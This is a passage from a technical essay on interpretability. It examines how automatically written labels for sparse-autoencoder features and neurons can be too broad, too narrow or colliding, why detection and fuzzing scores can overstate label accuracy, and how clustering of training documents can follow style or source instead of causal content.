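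1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record how active the feature is on each token.
2. Pick out the excerpts on which it is most active.
3. Show them to an explainer, which is another language model, and ask what they have in common.
4. Keep the answer, usually a phrase of a few words, as the label.

Newer versions of automatic labeling also include some excerpts where the feature is less active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten of the most active excerpts and five from each quartile of the feature's activations, for a total of at most 30 excerpts from about 500,000 tokens. If a feature is active on 1 percent of those tokens, the excerpts cover about 0.6 percent of the places where it is active.

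Each of these excerpts consists of the active token and up to 32 tokens before it, which can hide the upcoming text a feature predicts. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, describes such a case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). A neuron for the Titanic also seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. The analysis tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

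### What explainers get wrong

Let $A$ be the set of texts on which a feature is active, and $M$ the set of texts that match its label. The label is too broad if many texts in $M$ are outside $A$, and too narrow if many texts in $A$ are outside $M$. It can be both. If $A$ and $M$ each contain 1,000 texts and share 400, then 600 texts match the label without activating the feature, and another 600 activate it without matching the label.

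Features often respond to fewer languages than their labels suggest. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The test used 300 sentences and Gemma-3-27B features whose labels describe content, such as a topic. Each feature had been active on an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features failed to activate on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English rewording. They also failed on the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one, although the two differ only in their letters.

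The factor of four is probably too high. Karne selected features that were already active on the English sentence, which gives English rewordings an advantage, and therefore calls the figure an upper bound. The test also recorded activity only at the last token, so a feature that was active only on earlier tokens counted as a miss. The comparison between the two scripts is more convincing because the selection favored neither.

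Labels can be too narrow because they come mostly from a feature's strongest examples. Cammarata's Titanic neuron also responds, more weakly, to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, but someone who reads only the top excerpts would label it "the Titanic". A single weakly active token can put a document in a feature's group, so many documents in the group might never mention the ship.

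An explainer may also describe the subject of the excerpts and miss a pattern in their words. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the example of a feature that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". If these misspellings all came from letters, an explainer might label the feature "personal correspondence". *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) found a real case that looks similar, in which the automatic label of one feature seemed inaccurate. The feature's top excerpts suggested that it responds to verbs that take a body part as an argument, such as "raise" in "raise a hand".

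The reverse error is to get the words right but leave out the context. In one collection of features labeled by human experts, many have the label "plural nouns". According to the experts' notes, some of these are active in algebra, some in scientific writing and some in code. Someone who reads only the label would expect each one to respond to plural nouns everywhere.

Some labeling errors are probably random. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features, using Neuronpedia's labels as training targets. On new features, the model's descriptions predicted activity better than Neuronpedia's labels did. The paper attributes this to noise in the labels, which is plausible because a model trained on many labels can average out random mistakes, though it could not correct a mistake that is consistent across them.

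### Faults in the features themselves

No explainer can write a good short label for a polysemantic feature, one that responds to unrelated things. The classic example, cited by Anthropic (2023), is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a feature that is active on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles. A label that names only Socrates would miss the mentions of Los Angeles.

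Researchers developed SAEs largely to avoid such mixtures, but SAE training can also produce them. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows why in a simplified model. An SAE should reconstruct activations accurately while using few features at a time. In this model, if every feature stands for one concept, the average number of active features plus the average reconstruction error equals the average number of concepts per text.

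For example, suppose that legal vocabulary and a formal tone each occur in 10 percent of texts. They occur together in 9 percent, and each occurs alone in 1 percent. The average text then has 0.2 of these concepts, so separate features have a total loss of 0.2. A merged feature that activates only when both are present has an average activity of 0.09. It fails to reconstruct the 2 percent of texts with just one of the concepts, which adds an error of 0.02. Its total loss is 0.11, so merging the concepts lowers the loss. The label "legal vocabulary" would then fit most of the SAE's training texts, but it could badly misdescribe a fine-tuning set in which most formal answers have nothing to do with law.

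Another fault is absorption, in which a feature seems to cover a whole concept but has arbitrary exceptions, on which a different feature is active instead. One of the experts who tested DECODE found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". A second feature was active only on "state". Its label, "references to 'state'", was accurate, and the expert noticed nothing wrong until comparing the two features.

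Zhang and Wang describe a related fault, sharding, in which features have nearly the same effect but are active in different places. In one SAE, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", and the two were rarely active together. But adding either feature's direction to the model's activations made the same target word more likely by similar amounts. A reader of the labels could therefore mistake one influence for two, even if both labels are accurate.

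Their main result is that a judge model did slightly worse at predicting feature activity from labels when the features were those that account for the largest share of an SAE's total activity. They tested labels for more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs by giving the judge a label and asking it to rank three texts by how active the feature was. The judge got the order exactly right 61.8 percent of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share and 64.1 percent of the time for the rest, compared with 16.7 percent for random guessing.

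The gap is small, and two of the seven SAE designs showed no significant gap. One of these is JumpReLU, the design of the Gemma SAEs in Karne's study. A lower score could also mean that the label was poor, not the feature. However, Zhang and Wang also trained 210 SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts, where they could check the features without a judge, and the dominant features were again less likely to represent a single concept. This is a problem for attribution because rankings by total influence probably often favor the dominant features.

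### How DECODE sorted 16,384 features

DECODE is an interface that helps people work out whether a bad label comes from the feature or the explainer. For each feature, it shows 20 excerpts from across the activation range and three labels from different language models. Kim and colleagues use five categories. Well-Explained features have labels that fit. Incoherent Splitting, which extends the idea of absorption, and Noisy Activation, where the excerpts share no pattern, are problems with the feature. Missed Syntax and Missed Context are problems with the explainer.

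Three researchers with interpretability experience each spent about two hours sorting the features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. They judged some features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the others.

| Category | Source of the fault | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | none | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy Activation | feature | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
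| Missed Syntax | explainer | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed Context | explainer | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent Splitting | feature | 57 | 18 | 42 |

If these counts are roughly right, only about half the labels are good, and a better explainer wouldn't fix most of the bad ones. The explainers wrote a label for every noisy feature, and readers can't tell from a label's wording that its feature has no pattern.

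But the classifier assigned most of the categories behind these counts, since the experts each gave a final category by hand to only 85 to 106 features. Kim and colleagues compared the results with more careful judgments of 233 features, using a score that averages accuracy over the categories and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29. The 233 features were harder than average for the classifier, so it may have done better on other features. Each expert's sorting also recovered only 55 to 75 percent of the Well-Explained features, which suggests that the true share of noisy features may be lower than the counts indicate.

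A feature can also look noisy because nobody has found its pattern yet. One expert rejected the label "missing" after finding few matches for that idea in the excerpts, then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". A feature with two clear meanings could also easily end up under Noisy Activation, since Kim and colleagues acknowledge that DECODE has no category for polysemantic features. Their finding that feature faults outnumber explainer faults is plausible, because all three experts agree on it by a wide margin. However, the split between Missed Syntax and Missed Context is close to guesswork.

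### One label for many features

A label can accurately describe a feature but fail to identify it because it describes many other features equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision. McCann reanalyzed 722 features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M, that experts had labeled for an earlier project on feature circuits. The experts used only 235 distinct labels. About 82 percent of the features share their label with at least one other, and 101 are labeled "plural nouns".

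The average label covers about three features, but this understates how many features typically share a label, because most features have one of the popular labels. A feature picked at random shares its label with at least 19 others on average, based on the counts for the 15 most common labels alone.

McCann measures the loss in bits. Identifying one feature among 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.50$ bits. If a label applies to $n_a$ features, someone who knows the label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits to tell which one it is. The average over all features is

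$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{722} \log_2 n_a \approx 2.85$$

where $F$ is the feature and $A$ its label. A label therefore supplies 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, or 70 percent. The missing 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

McCann also proves that the usual way of scoring labels cannot detect collision. A detection score measures how well a judge model can predict from the label which texts activate a feature. The score depends only on the label and on which test texts activate the feature, so two features with the same label and the same activating texts must get the same score. A high score therefore cannot show that the label distinguishes one feature from the other.

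The proof is correct, but it covers the case that matters least for attribution. If two features are active on exactly the same documents, their groups are identical, so it doesn't matter which one the analyst meant. A shared label causes more trouble when the features are active on different documents, such as one for plural nouns in algebra and one for plural nouns in code. Their detection scores can differ, but a high score still doesn't show that the label distinguishes the two features.

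McCann's proposed discrimination score does test for this. For a feature $f$, it takes the $k$ features whose activity overlaps most with $f$'s. For each neighbor $g$, it collects pairs of texts, one that activates $f$ but not $g$ and one that activates $g$ but not $f$. The judge receives the label of $f$ and estimates how likely $f$ is to be active on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher estimate to the text that activates $f$. If the label "plural nouns" fits $f$ and $g$ equally well, the score will be about 0.5. McCann estimates that with eight neighbors and four pairs for each, the score takes about 32 times as much compute as an ordinary detection score.

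Another proposal, which takes less compute, is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. An explainer could easily evade this penalty by labeling half of these features "nouns in the plural" instead of "plural nouns", which would halve the penalty without adding any information.

McCann, the paper's only author, has not tried the discrimination score, and the numbers come from one collection of human labels. McCann expects automatic labels to collide even more, but nobody has checked this at scale. Most of the collection's common labels concern grammatical number, so a random sample of features would probably have more varied labels. The 101 "plural nouns" features are also spread over 18 places in the two models, so someone who works with one SAE at one layer would have about six candidates to confuse, not 101. The total of 722 features is slightly unclear,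 since McCann reports 470 from one model, 277 from the other and one duplicate, which doesn't add up to 722.

### Do neurons have one job each?

In late 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, OpenAI's project found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

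Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures are extensions of one original meaning. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An explainer given only the first and last kinds of example would miss the connection. Cammarata concedes that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how far one looks into weak activations.

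*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a more detailed study of another Qwen model. Most neurons had one type of role, or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were truly polysemantic. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge using these descriptions could tell texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95 percent accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do.

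*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program, examines what neurons add to a model's output. In at most about 1 percent of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the prompt is about either the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An older automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

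None of this contradicts Zhang and Wang, who studied SAE features, not neurons. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers one way to reconcile the two sides. It predicts that models squeeze many concepts into the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from layer to layer, but not into neurons. The SAE that Kim and colleagues examined was trained on the residual stream, so its features could be messy even if the neurons are clean.

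It is also unclear how much easier a large model is to explain when its neurons are clean. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a LessWrong post by inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest model in that family needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

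The John neuron shows another difficulty for attribution to training data. Its effect on the output is simple, but the documents on which it is active could include both hacking guides and Bible commentary. A label based on those documents would seem to describe two concepts, while the label "John" would describe the effect but give little information about the documents' subjects.

### Removing documents by their label

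A wrong label does harm when someone trusts it and either removes the documents that match the label, rather than those on which the feature is active, or reports that a theme is no longer in the data.

Suppose a feature is active on the 1,000 fine-tuning documents that cause some behavior. If the label is too broad and also matches 2,000 harmless documents, a filter based on it will stop the behavior but delete those documents too. The analyst may then conclude that everything matching the label contributes to the behavior, when only a third of it does. If the label is too narrow and matches only 200 of the 1,000, the other 800 may well be enough to sustain the behavior, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the feature is not involved. The same can happen with a polysemantic feature. If a feature is active on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles but its label names only Socrates,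 the filter will remove the Socrates documents and leave the Los Angeles documents, even if those cause the behavior.

When a label misses a word pattern, the documents that match the label may barely overlap with those that activate the feature. If a feature labeled "personal correspondence" actually responds to misspellings, a filter based on the label would remove well-spelled letters and leave misspelled forum posts in the data. When a label misses a context, the filter removes too many documents. A filter for "plural nouns" would remove nearly every document, even if the feature is active only on algebra.

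Absorption can mislead even an analyst who filters by the feature's activity. Removing every document on which the "sta" feature is active would leave documents whose only word beginning with "sta" is "state". An analyst who trusted the label would believe that all words beginning with "sta" were gone. If the behavior persisted, the analyst would conclude that these words did not contribute to it. Similarly, filtering by a flattery feature could miss documents that contain flattery in Serbian.

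Collision mostly affects people trying to repeat the work. If a paper reports only that "plural nouns" documents caused a behavior, and six features at that layer have this label, another team has to guess which feature was used and may remove quite different documents. Publishing the feature's number and the list of documents would avoid this.

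## Why a high label score does not show that a label is right

Researchers usually score an automatic label by having a second language model use it to predict something about the feature. The label gets a high score if the predictions are good. This catches many bad labels, but a label can score above 90 percent even when the feature is inactive on most of the documents that fit the label.

### What each score compares

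Simulation, the oldest of these scores, comes from OpenAI's 2023 work on explaining neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) added several scores that take less compute, including detection and fuzzing. They also added an intervention score, which concerns a feature's effects instead of its activity.

| Score | What the scorer receives | What the score measures |
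|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the label and a text | correlation between predicted and actual activity on each token |
| Detection | the label and a mix of texts | how well the scorer separates texts on which the feature is active from other texts |
| Fuzzing | the label and texts with some tokens marked | how well the scorer tells rightly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones |
| Intervention | texts that the model wrote with and without an intervention on the feature | how much more probable the intervention makes the label |

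For a label $z$, the intervention score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention})] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the scorer gives the label after reading the text. If the intervention typically raises this probability from 0.001 to 0.004, the score is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. A very strong intervention can make a model produce nearly the same words every time, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the model's next-token predictions by the same amount.

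The scores agree only partly. Across 600 features, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. In fuzzing, the wrongly marked tokens come from texts on which the feature is active, so the score measures only whether the label fits the right words in those texts. Detection is the more relevant score for attribution, because attribution sorts whole documents into groups.

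### A score of 93 percent for a label that is mostly wrong

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of 100,000 documents, nearly all of those 1,000 are wine reviews, and the explainer labels the feature "food and drink". The label fits 10 percent of all the documents and 95 percent of the 1,000 where the feature is active.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 950 | 9,050 | 10,000 |
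| Label does not fit | 50 | 89,950 | 90,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

A balanced detection test uses equal numbers of active and inactive documents. A scorer that applies the label perfectly correctly classifies 95 percent of the active documents and 90.9 percent of the inactive ones, so the label scores about 93 percent. Yet only 9.5 percent of the documents that fit the label (950 of 10,000) activate the feature.

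The two numbers differ so much because only one of them depends on how common the feature is. Let $\pi$ be the share of documents on which the feature is active, $h$ the share of active documents that fit the label, and $f$ the share of inactive documents that fit it. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{h + (1-f)}{2}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

where precision is the share of documents fitting the label that activate the feature. With the same $h$ and $f$, precision would be 91 percent if the feature were active on half of all documents. Most SAE features are rare, so even a small $f$ produces far more false matches than true ones.

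Balancing the test is reasonable, because without it a scorer that always answered "inactive" would be right 99 percent of the time. But other common measures have the same weakness on balanced data. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of active texts found, because features are inactive far more often than active. But it computes F1 on 50 active and 50 inactive texts, so the score does not reflect that imbalance. In the wine example, F1 is 0.93 on a balanced set and 0.17 on the real mix of documents.

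A test whose active texts are all among a feature's strongest examples can miss the opposite error, a label that is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from a feature's strongest examples did worse on its weaker ones. They noticed this because they took test texts from every tenth of the activation range.

### Harder negative examples

Randomly chosen inactive documents make an easy test because few of them resemble the active ones. If half of the inactive documents in the wine example were about food and drink, the label's score would fall from 93 to 72.5 percent. If all of them were, it would fall to 47.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

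In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test labels on sentences that do not activate the feature but are similar to ones that do. They argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad, the error that tests with random inactive sentences are least likely to detect.

Quirke and colleagues trained an SAE-like network whose features are either on or off, and looked closely at one feature that had perfect detection and fuzzing scores. Its label described the verb "search" and its variants. The feature was active on some occurrences of these words but inactive on several others, including one in a list of book titles. They attribute the misleading scores partly to the random negatives.

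A perfect score on 50 random negatives is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a label fits 4 percent of the documents where the feature is inactive, there is about a 13 percent chance that a random sample of 50 will contain none that it fits. For a feature that is active on 1 percent of documents, such a label would have a precision of only about 20 percent, even if it fit every active document. The "search" feature may do better than this at sorting documents, because the missed words were in texts where the feature was active on another word.

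Altering a text can also expose a wrong label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026) reports that inserting a few tokens into a text was enough to activate 45 to 90 percent of the features that had seemed to respond to reasoning. These features probably respond to words that often accompany reasoning.

Harder negatives make scores harder to compare, because a score then depends on how similar the negatives are. For an attribution claim, measuring precision directly in the training data would be more useful. An analyst could take 200 documents that fit the label and count how many activate the feature, then take 200 that activate the feature and count how many fit the label. In the wine example, the counts would be about 19 and 190.

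### Labels for networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) labeled and scored features in randomized and untrained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In others, they kept the original token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model, and randomized the rest. They also tested the models as they were before training.

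As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so the model received no consistent information about the text. They then trained SAEs on all these versions, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and score the labels.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, where random networks scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Label scores can therefore distinguish trained from random networks in some cases, but a high average score does not show that a network learned anything.

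One reply is that a random network still passes on real structure in the text, as the random copies of BERT did. Heap and colleagues show how this could happen in a simple case. Suppose a token's vector is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and $z$ records which few features are present. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions, but the same few features are present, so an SAE may be able to find them. In the experiments, features of random networks were mostly active on a single token or a few different tokens, while features of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

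If a random network has a feature that is active on the word "river", the label "river" is correct, and the documents in the feature's group do mention rivers. So high-scoring labels may still be correct, which helps an attribution claim. But the experiment shows that a good label is weak evidence that the concept matters to the model, because a model that had learned nothing could provide an equally well-labeled group.

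### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the direction each feature adds. In their "soft-frozen" version, every decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point.

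Korznikov and colleagues tested 200 features from each SAE on Gemma-2-2B, using 50 active and 50 random inactive texts per feature. Labels had an average accuracy of 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (0.87 in the abstract). The two SAEs also worked about equally well for editing facts in the model's output. They conclude that current metrics cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

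The conclusion is reasonable, but the soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds. Its encoder was free to learn when each feature should be active, and a detection score depends only on that. Its decoder could also learn a good deal. Because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a decoder direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real concept, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

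A better test of label scores is the version with a frozen encoder, in which random weights largely determine when each feature is active. Only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7, so the scores did show that most of them were hard to describe. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

Their experiment on artificial data is perhaps more worrying. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of four SAE designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The fourth recovered 43 percent. The SAEs found almost only the most common features, so an attribution method that relies on an SAE could easily miss a rare theme, however good its labels are.

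### Scores that change with the pipeline

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, another ICML paper, measured how much a feature's score depends on choices that should not matter. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of active examples, the explainer and the wording of the label. For each choice, they computed an intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

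Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the same feature's score across conditions. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores when the condition changes, while a value near 0 means that a feature's score in one condition gives almost no information about its score in another. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

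| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Averages hide most of this instability. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, but the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict. Comparing the labels would not have revealed the problem, because they stayed similar in meaning while the scores changed.

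The design of the SAE mattered much less. For simulation scores on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the design for less than 7 percent. So when two papers report different label scores for their SAEs, the difference may come from their pipelines. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found related problems in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, and recommended against using two of its other metrics.

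Larger tests would probably remove some of the noise. If a label's true accuracy is 85 percent, the standard error is about 8 percentage points in a test on 20 texts and about 2.5 in a test on 200. Differences between corpora are harder to address. Some are legitimate, since a feature for code will look different on Wikipedia. But rankings also failed to carry over between the Pile and C4, which are both broad text collections. A good score on the Pile therefore gives little assurance that a label from a public catalogue fits a fine-tuning dataset.

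Defenders of label scores can reply that the scores still rank labels within one pipeline. Van der Ben and colleagues also want to keep them, because no other method scales as well. The ranking argument is most convincing when two labels for the same feature are scored on the same texts, since an unlucky draw of texts then affects both. Such a comparison could help decide whether "slavery and race relations" or "opinionated assertions" better describes the top feature in Kowal and colleagues' example. The test texts would have to come from Misaligned Opinions and include strong opinions unrelated to race. The comparison would directly support the premise that the label is true of the group, although the better of two labels may still be poor.

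Ranking different features by their scores is much less reliable, as the results for different draws show. Even a stable score would not prove that a label identifies only one feature, since different features can receive the same label.

### Predicting activity and predicting effects

A label can predict where a feature is active without predicting the effect of changing the feature. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were early to test the two separately, using GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether a neuron was active on all and only the texts that mention the concept in its label, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test and showed little or no causal effect on the second.

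Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that data on natural activity cannot, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and $b$ is zero on every natural text. A model that outputs $a$ and a model that outputs $a + 5b$ behave identically on all of these texts, but steering by adding 1 to $b$ leaves the first output unchanged and raises the second by 5.

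In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis, but their overall results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, predictions from the model's gradients got the direction of the effect right in 91 to 97 percent of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17 to 35 percent for predictions from a linear probe. The probe was probably right less than half the time because it used only the last token and therefore often predicted no change.

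Label scores are somewhat related to features' effects on the model. Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of one network by fuzzing score, divided them into bins with similar total activity, and switched off one bin at a time. Most bins affected the model's loss about equally, but two with very high scores affected it more.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared label scores with steering performance across 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. The label score was each SAE's average detection accuracy. For the steering score, a judge model rated whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In roughly 65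 percent of pairs of SAEs, the one with the better label score also steered better. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs and disappeared for those with many active features.

These are averages over whole SAEs, so they don't show how well an individual label's score predicts that feature's effect. Part of the correlation may also come from the labels themselves. If the judge looks for the concept named in a wrong label, the feature will seem to steer badly even when it has a strong and consistent effect.

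SAE researchers also reply that poor steering results often come from choosing the wrong features. Wang and colleagues selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering scores by 52.52 percent over an earlier selection method. They tried several subsets per SAE and kept the best, however, which may inflate the gain. After this selection, the correlation between label scores and steering was about zero.

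Better steering does little to support an attribution claim, because steering changes the activations of a finished model and attribution concerns what the training documents did to it. For example, adding a flattery direction might make a model flatter its users even if its fine-tuning data contained no flattery, because the model could have learned the concept during pretraining. If well-chosen features beat simple baselines at steering, that would still be a good reason to use SAEs to control a model.

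A more relevant defense is that SAEs are useful for exploration. According to *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025), the disappointing results come from tasks that involve acting on concepts researchers already know. Weak steering is therefore not a reason to stop using SAEs to look for unexpected themes in training data.

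## Groups that follow surface style instead of causal content

A label can describe a group accurately and still name a property that doesn't cause the behavior, because the documents in a group usually share more than their subject. Surface style is the format, length, vocabulary, tone and origin of a text, rather than its meaning. Causal content is any property of the training data that would change the model's behavior if it alone were altered. Suppose a model is trained on flattering answers that are also chatty and full of exclamation marks. If the model is just as flattering when the answers are rewritten in a dry tone, but stops flattering when the praise is cut and the tone is kept, then the praise is the causal content.

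The causal content of training data can include its style. If a model puts half its sentences in bold, the most likely cause is bold text in its training answers, whatever those answers discuss. The Gemini model that was confused about dates improved when a different model wrote the answers to the same prompts, so the origin of the answers mattered in that case. A group that follows style can therefore be valid, but it is misleading if its label names a theme when it was the style that changed the model.

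### Clustering follows the largest differences

The most common clustering method, k-means, sorts documents into a chosen number of groups so that the squared distances between documents and their group's average add up to as little as possible. Take four documents, each described by two numbers. The first number stands for content and is 1 or −1, and the second stands for style and is 2 or −2:

$$(1, 2), \quad (1, -2), \quad (-1, 2), \quad (-1, -2)$$

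Splitting the four documents by style gives groups with averages $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$. Every document is 1 unit from its group's average, so the sum of squared distances is $4 \times 1^2 = 4$. Splitting them by content gives averages $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Every document is then 2 units away, and the sum is $4 \times 2^2 = 16$. With two groups, k-means therefore splits by style. If the content values were 3 and −3 instead, splitting by style would give a sum of 36 and splitting by content a sum of 16, so k-means would split by content. The result depends only on which property the embedding spreads out more, which may be unrelated to which property affects the behavior.

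Using more groups helps only partly. The extra groups may divide each style by content, but a single theme is then split across several groups. For example, if flattering answers come in two styles and have a total influence of 10, each of their two groups has an influence of about 5, and an unrelated group with an influence of 6 ranks above both.

When a collection has several sources, its text embeddings can cluster by source instead of by topic. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) clustered US senators' tweets together with summaries of congressional bills, and some clusters consisted mostly of tweets and others mostly of bill summaries. In a collection of Swiss court summaries in German and French, the direction of greatest variation in the embeddings separated the two languages almost exactly. Post-training datasets often combine several sources too,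 so an analyst could easily mistake a difference between sources for a theme.

Fan and colleagues describe a document's embedding as a sum:

$$x = B_z z + B_c c + B_u u + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is the content of interest, $c$ is a known nuisance such as source or language, $u$ is any unknown nuisance, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The matrices $B$ determine how strongly each one affects the embedding. A comparison of two embeddings reflects all of these. To remove $c$, Fan and colleagues use LEACE, which changes the embeddings as little as possible while removing all linear correlation with $c$. In the example with four documents, LEACE would set every style value to zero, and k-means would then split by content.

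One test of erasing source information from text embeddings used newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders already labeled with 21 policy topics. The main measure was purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. With all three sources combined, erasure raised purity for all ten embedding models, from 0.33 to 0.48 for the best one and from 0.21 to 0.30 for the worst. The effect on searches was larger. When one model searched for the German or Italian counterpart of a Swiss court summary, the right document came first 17.5 percent of the time before erasure and 82.6 percent afterwards.

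These are large improvements, but a purity of 0.48 means that more than half of the documents were in clusters where another topic was more common. The method also requires the source or language of every document. It didn't help with news articles from dozens of sources, many of which supplied only a few articles, and automatically generated labels brought no measurable improvement.

A more basic problem is that erasing style also removes content when the two are correlated. If the content and style values in the simple example had a correlation of 0.8, erasing style would remove 64 percent ($0.8^2$) of the variance in content. So if most flattering answers come from one source, erasing the source will also erase much of the flattery. If the style is what changed the model, erasing it removes the property the analyst needs to find. It seems sensible to cluster both with and without erasure,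 as long as the analyst reports both results.

### What embeddings record about style

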